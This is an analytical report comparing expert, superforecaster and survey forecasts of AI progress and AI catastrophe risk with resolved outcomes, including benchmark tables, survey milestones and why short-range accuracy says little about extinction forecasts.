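By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities each group had given to the four AI results that occurred. Three are scores on benchmarks (standard tests for AI models), and the fourth is a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

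| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Experts and superforecasters both expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. The Olympiad result alone favours the experts' view of AI progress by a likelihood ratio of 8.6/2.3, or about 3.7. Multiplying the ratios for all four results gives about 65, but the same advances in language models produced all four results, so they are not independent and the combined ratio should be far lower.

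Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, well within what chance could produce. The experts were less accurate on climate technology, where both groups overestimated progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

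In both fields the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did, and this made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. They may have forecast AI better because they knew more about it. Or they may have had the optimism that people often have about the technology they study, which happened to be correct in one field but not the other. Four related AI results aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

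Expertise clearly helped. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile. But individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it still did not clearly beat extending the trend. As in Tetlock's study, knowing that someone was an expert helped separate the informed from the uninformed but was little help in deciding whom to believe among the informed.

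The institute also checked whether the more accurate forecasters gave higher or lower estimates of the long-run risks. For each risk, the correlation was close to zero and not statistically significant. With at most 169 people, the analysis could easily have missed a true correlation of about 0.15, and many of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI. Still, this is the most direct evidence available on whether good forecasters are more or less worried about extinction.

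### Newer forecasts of AI progress

The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of experts has also underestimated AI progress on at least one question. In late 2025, the institute asked the panel to predict the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% within weeks of the survey closing.

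The benchmark's organisers keep changing the problems, so later models could score lower on harder sets. The institute will count the best score on any set, so the answer to its question will be at least 33%. But a reader of the report pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Four earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would solve five or more out of 15 about 5% of the time. The experts were wrong about the record, but the result is weaker evidence that they were as wrong about the models' underlying ability.

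Some panelists came much closer, with the top quarter of superforecasters expecting at least 60% by 2030. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts comes from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. A cue that reliably identified the better forecasters would therefore be valuable, and the institute plans to look for these forecasters as more of its questions resolve.

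A more worried group did better over a shorter period. At the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, 421 people took a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, and forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the outcomes.

| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
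| RE-Bench (AI research engineering; human reference = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.625% |

Three-quarters of these forecasters gave more than a 10% chance that human-level machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. Most who had worked in AI had done so for five years or less. Their results show that junior, very worried people can forecast benchmarks well, at least a year ahead. The results don't show that worried people forecast better than others, because the survey had few unworried participants.

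Their one overestimate among the benchmarks may be partly due to flaws in the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified and found that at least 59.4% of those had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 16% of the whole set, so a model may not have been able to reach 88% just by solving the problems correctly. Epoch AI had doubted this explanation, citing earlier estimates that only 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed.

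### Survey milestones against events

AI Impacts asks researchers when AI will be able to do particular tasks, and some of the 2023 answers can already be compared with what has happened since. Grace and colleagues counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do it within a year. A task can therefore become feasible before anyone attempts it, so the third column below is a judgment, not an official result.

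| Task | Date given a 50% chance in 2023 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune a language model without help | by 2028 | Probably met |
| Build a payment-processing website from scratch | by 2028 | Probably met |
| Write a song that passes for a hit artist's new one | by 2028 | Unclear |
| Research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper | about 2042 | Not yet shown |
| Prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | about 2045 | Possibly met |
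| Solve a long-standing problem in mathematics | about 2050 | Claimed |

RE-Bench includes tasks in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, and the best model's average on the benchmark beat the human reference in 2025. The evidence for the website is indirect: METR estimated in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. Both forecast dates were sensible, though perhaps slightly late.

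The mathematics forecasts look much too late. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026) describes results that include many computer-checked proofs. The same model produced OpenAI's September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Some of the unchecked papers may contain errors, and journals review such work slowly. But if even a few of the results hold up and are as important as they seem, AI reached these milestones about two decades before the survey's dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts had also given only a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040.

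Research papers in machine learning are a counterexample. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. So the respondents seem to have underestimated AI more on tasks whose answers a computer can check than on tasks that require judging what is worth finding out.

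The respondents' revisions also suggest that they had underestimated the pace of progress. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected date moved earlier for 21 of 32 tasks and later for 11, and the date for HLMI has moved earlier in every round. Good forecasters often revise their estimates, but they shouldn't be able to predict the direction in advance. Readers who see a group repeatedly revise in the same direction can reasonably expect the next revision to go that way too.

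Older surveys erred in the other direction. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, describe an early 1970s poll of 67 British and American computer scientists, about one in six of whom expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years. In their own survey of 2012 and 2013, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that by 2022 machines would do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Such machines did not arrive by then, but that hardly counts against a 10% forecast.

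### Employer, seniority and level of concern

Nobody appears to have published the accuracy of AI forecasts broken down by the forecaster's employer or seniority. This is a serious gap because readers often treat people at frontier companies as either the best informed or the most biased. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* says the field has too few resolved forecasts to check anyone's calibration. It also notes that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about risk and timing. If so, knowing where a speaker works is less useful than one might expect for predicting their views, and even less useful for judging whether those views are right.

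Müller and Bostrom provide a small comparison of experts by eminence. The 29 respondents from a list of the most-cited AI researchers gave a median date of 2050 for a 50% chance of human-level machines, as did Greek AI researchers. Participants at conferences on artificial general intelligence gave 2040. Their mean probability of existential catastrophe was 24%, compared with 8% for the most-cited researchers. Neither the dates nor the probabilities can be checked for accuracy yet, so the comparison shows only that people with different backgrounds disagree.

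The persuasion tournament found no relationship between level of concern and accuracy. In a related comparison, Epoch AI looked at people who expected HLMI by 2030 and people who expected it later. The later group did very slightly better on the 2025 questions, but the difference was not statistically significant. People who expect fast progress often worry more, but not always, and Epoch AI does not report accuracy by level of concern.

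Researchers could fill much of this gap without any new forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute knows who is on its panel, and it could publish separate scores for company employees, academics and safety researchers as more questions resolve. The panel predicts much slower progress than leaders of AI companies do, so the same questions will also show which group was closer.

### Why scores on near questions do not settle the extinction question

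Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1% per decade and another puts it at 10%. If each spreads the risk evenly over the decade, the first gives a year without a catastrophe a probability of about 99.9%, and the second gives it about 99.0%. After such a year, a reader should favour the first forecaster by a factor of only about 1.01. After t years without a catastrophe,

odds on the 1% forecaster = starting odds × (0.99/0.90)^(t/10)

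A reader who began with even odds would need about 240 such quiet years to reach ten to one. On the separate question of AI progress, the single Olympiad result shifted the odds between experts and superforecasters as much as about 140 quiet years would shift the odds here. If the danger begins only when much more capable systems exist, quiet years before then provide even less evidence. And if the worried forecaster is right about extinction, nobody will be alive to score the forecasts.

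Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, say that feedback in this field is slow and that there are no good short-term substitutes for the long-run outcome. A substitute has to be a near-term event on which the two sides disagree, but the tournament's most worried participants made fairly ordinary short-range forecasts. When both sides predict the same thing for 2030, the result can't show which side is more accurate.

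One tournament question that may help is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he does, the likelihood ratio will be 9 in favour of the experts, but if he doesn't, it will be about 0.92, which is very weak evidence for the superforecasters. Even if the experts win, it will again be on a question about how fast AI progresses.

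The superforecasters underestimated how quickly AI models would improve, which is a different error from underestimating the danger. Someone who corrects for the faster pace should usually raise their estimate of the risk this century, since powerful systems will have more time to cause harm. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and that of the AI experts who answered rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times, so most of the disagreement was about what such machines would do, which benchmarks don't directly test. Only about 20 AI experts answered, so the exact ratios are uncertain.

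A few questions in the AI Digest survey were more directly about danger. Forecasters estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The forecasters had underestimated how much models would help people without expert training make such weapons, which suggests that even worried people can be too relaxed about a particular hazard. But OpenAI assigns these ratings itself, and a model that could help someone build a weapon is still far from causing a catastrophe.

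The table sets out what is known about each cue. The third column comes entirely from fields other than AI.

| Cue | How people use it | Evidence of validity elsewhere | Evidence in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Widely, but more readily when they like the conclusion | Separate experts from novices; rank experts poorly in politics and the life sciences | Experts beat the public, tied with superforecasters overall and did better on four AI results |
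| Fame | To choose whom to quote or believe | Political experts popular with the media were, if anything, less accurate | No scored comparison |
| Track record | Probably too little, because it takes effort to check | Good for short-range geopolitics; year-to-year correlation of about 0.65 | Superforecasters did worse than experts on AI progress; near-term accuracy did not go with high or low extinction estimates |
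| Interest | To discount statements that benefit the speaker | Sponsored medical studies were 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions | No accuracy figures by employer or funder |
| Independence | Too little, since repeated sources persuade almost as well as separate ones | Influence can create agreement without accuracy, but can help when people have equal influence | The median forecast beat typical individuals by about one standard deviation |
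| Confidence | As a sign of knowledge | Good where feedback is frequent; poor among political experts | Too few resolved forecasts to judge calibration |
| Costly acts | As a sign of sincerity | No scored comparison known | No scored comparison |
| Willingness to revise | As a sign of honesty and care | Frequent, small revisions went with accuracy in geopolitics | No scored comparison; few people changed their minds in the tournament |
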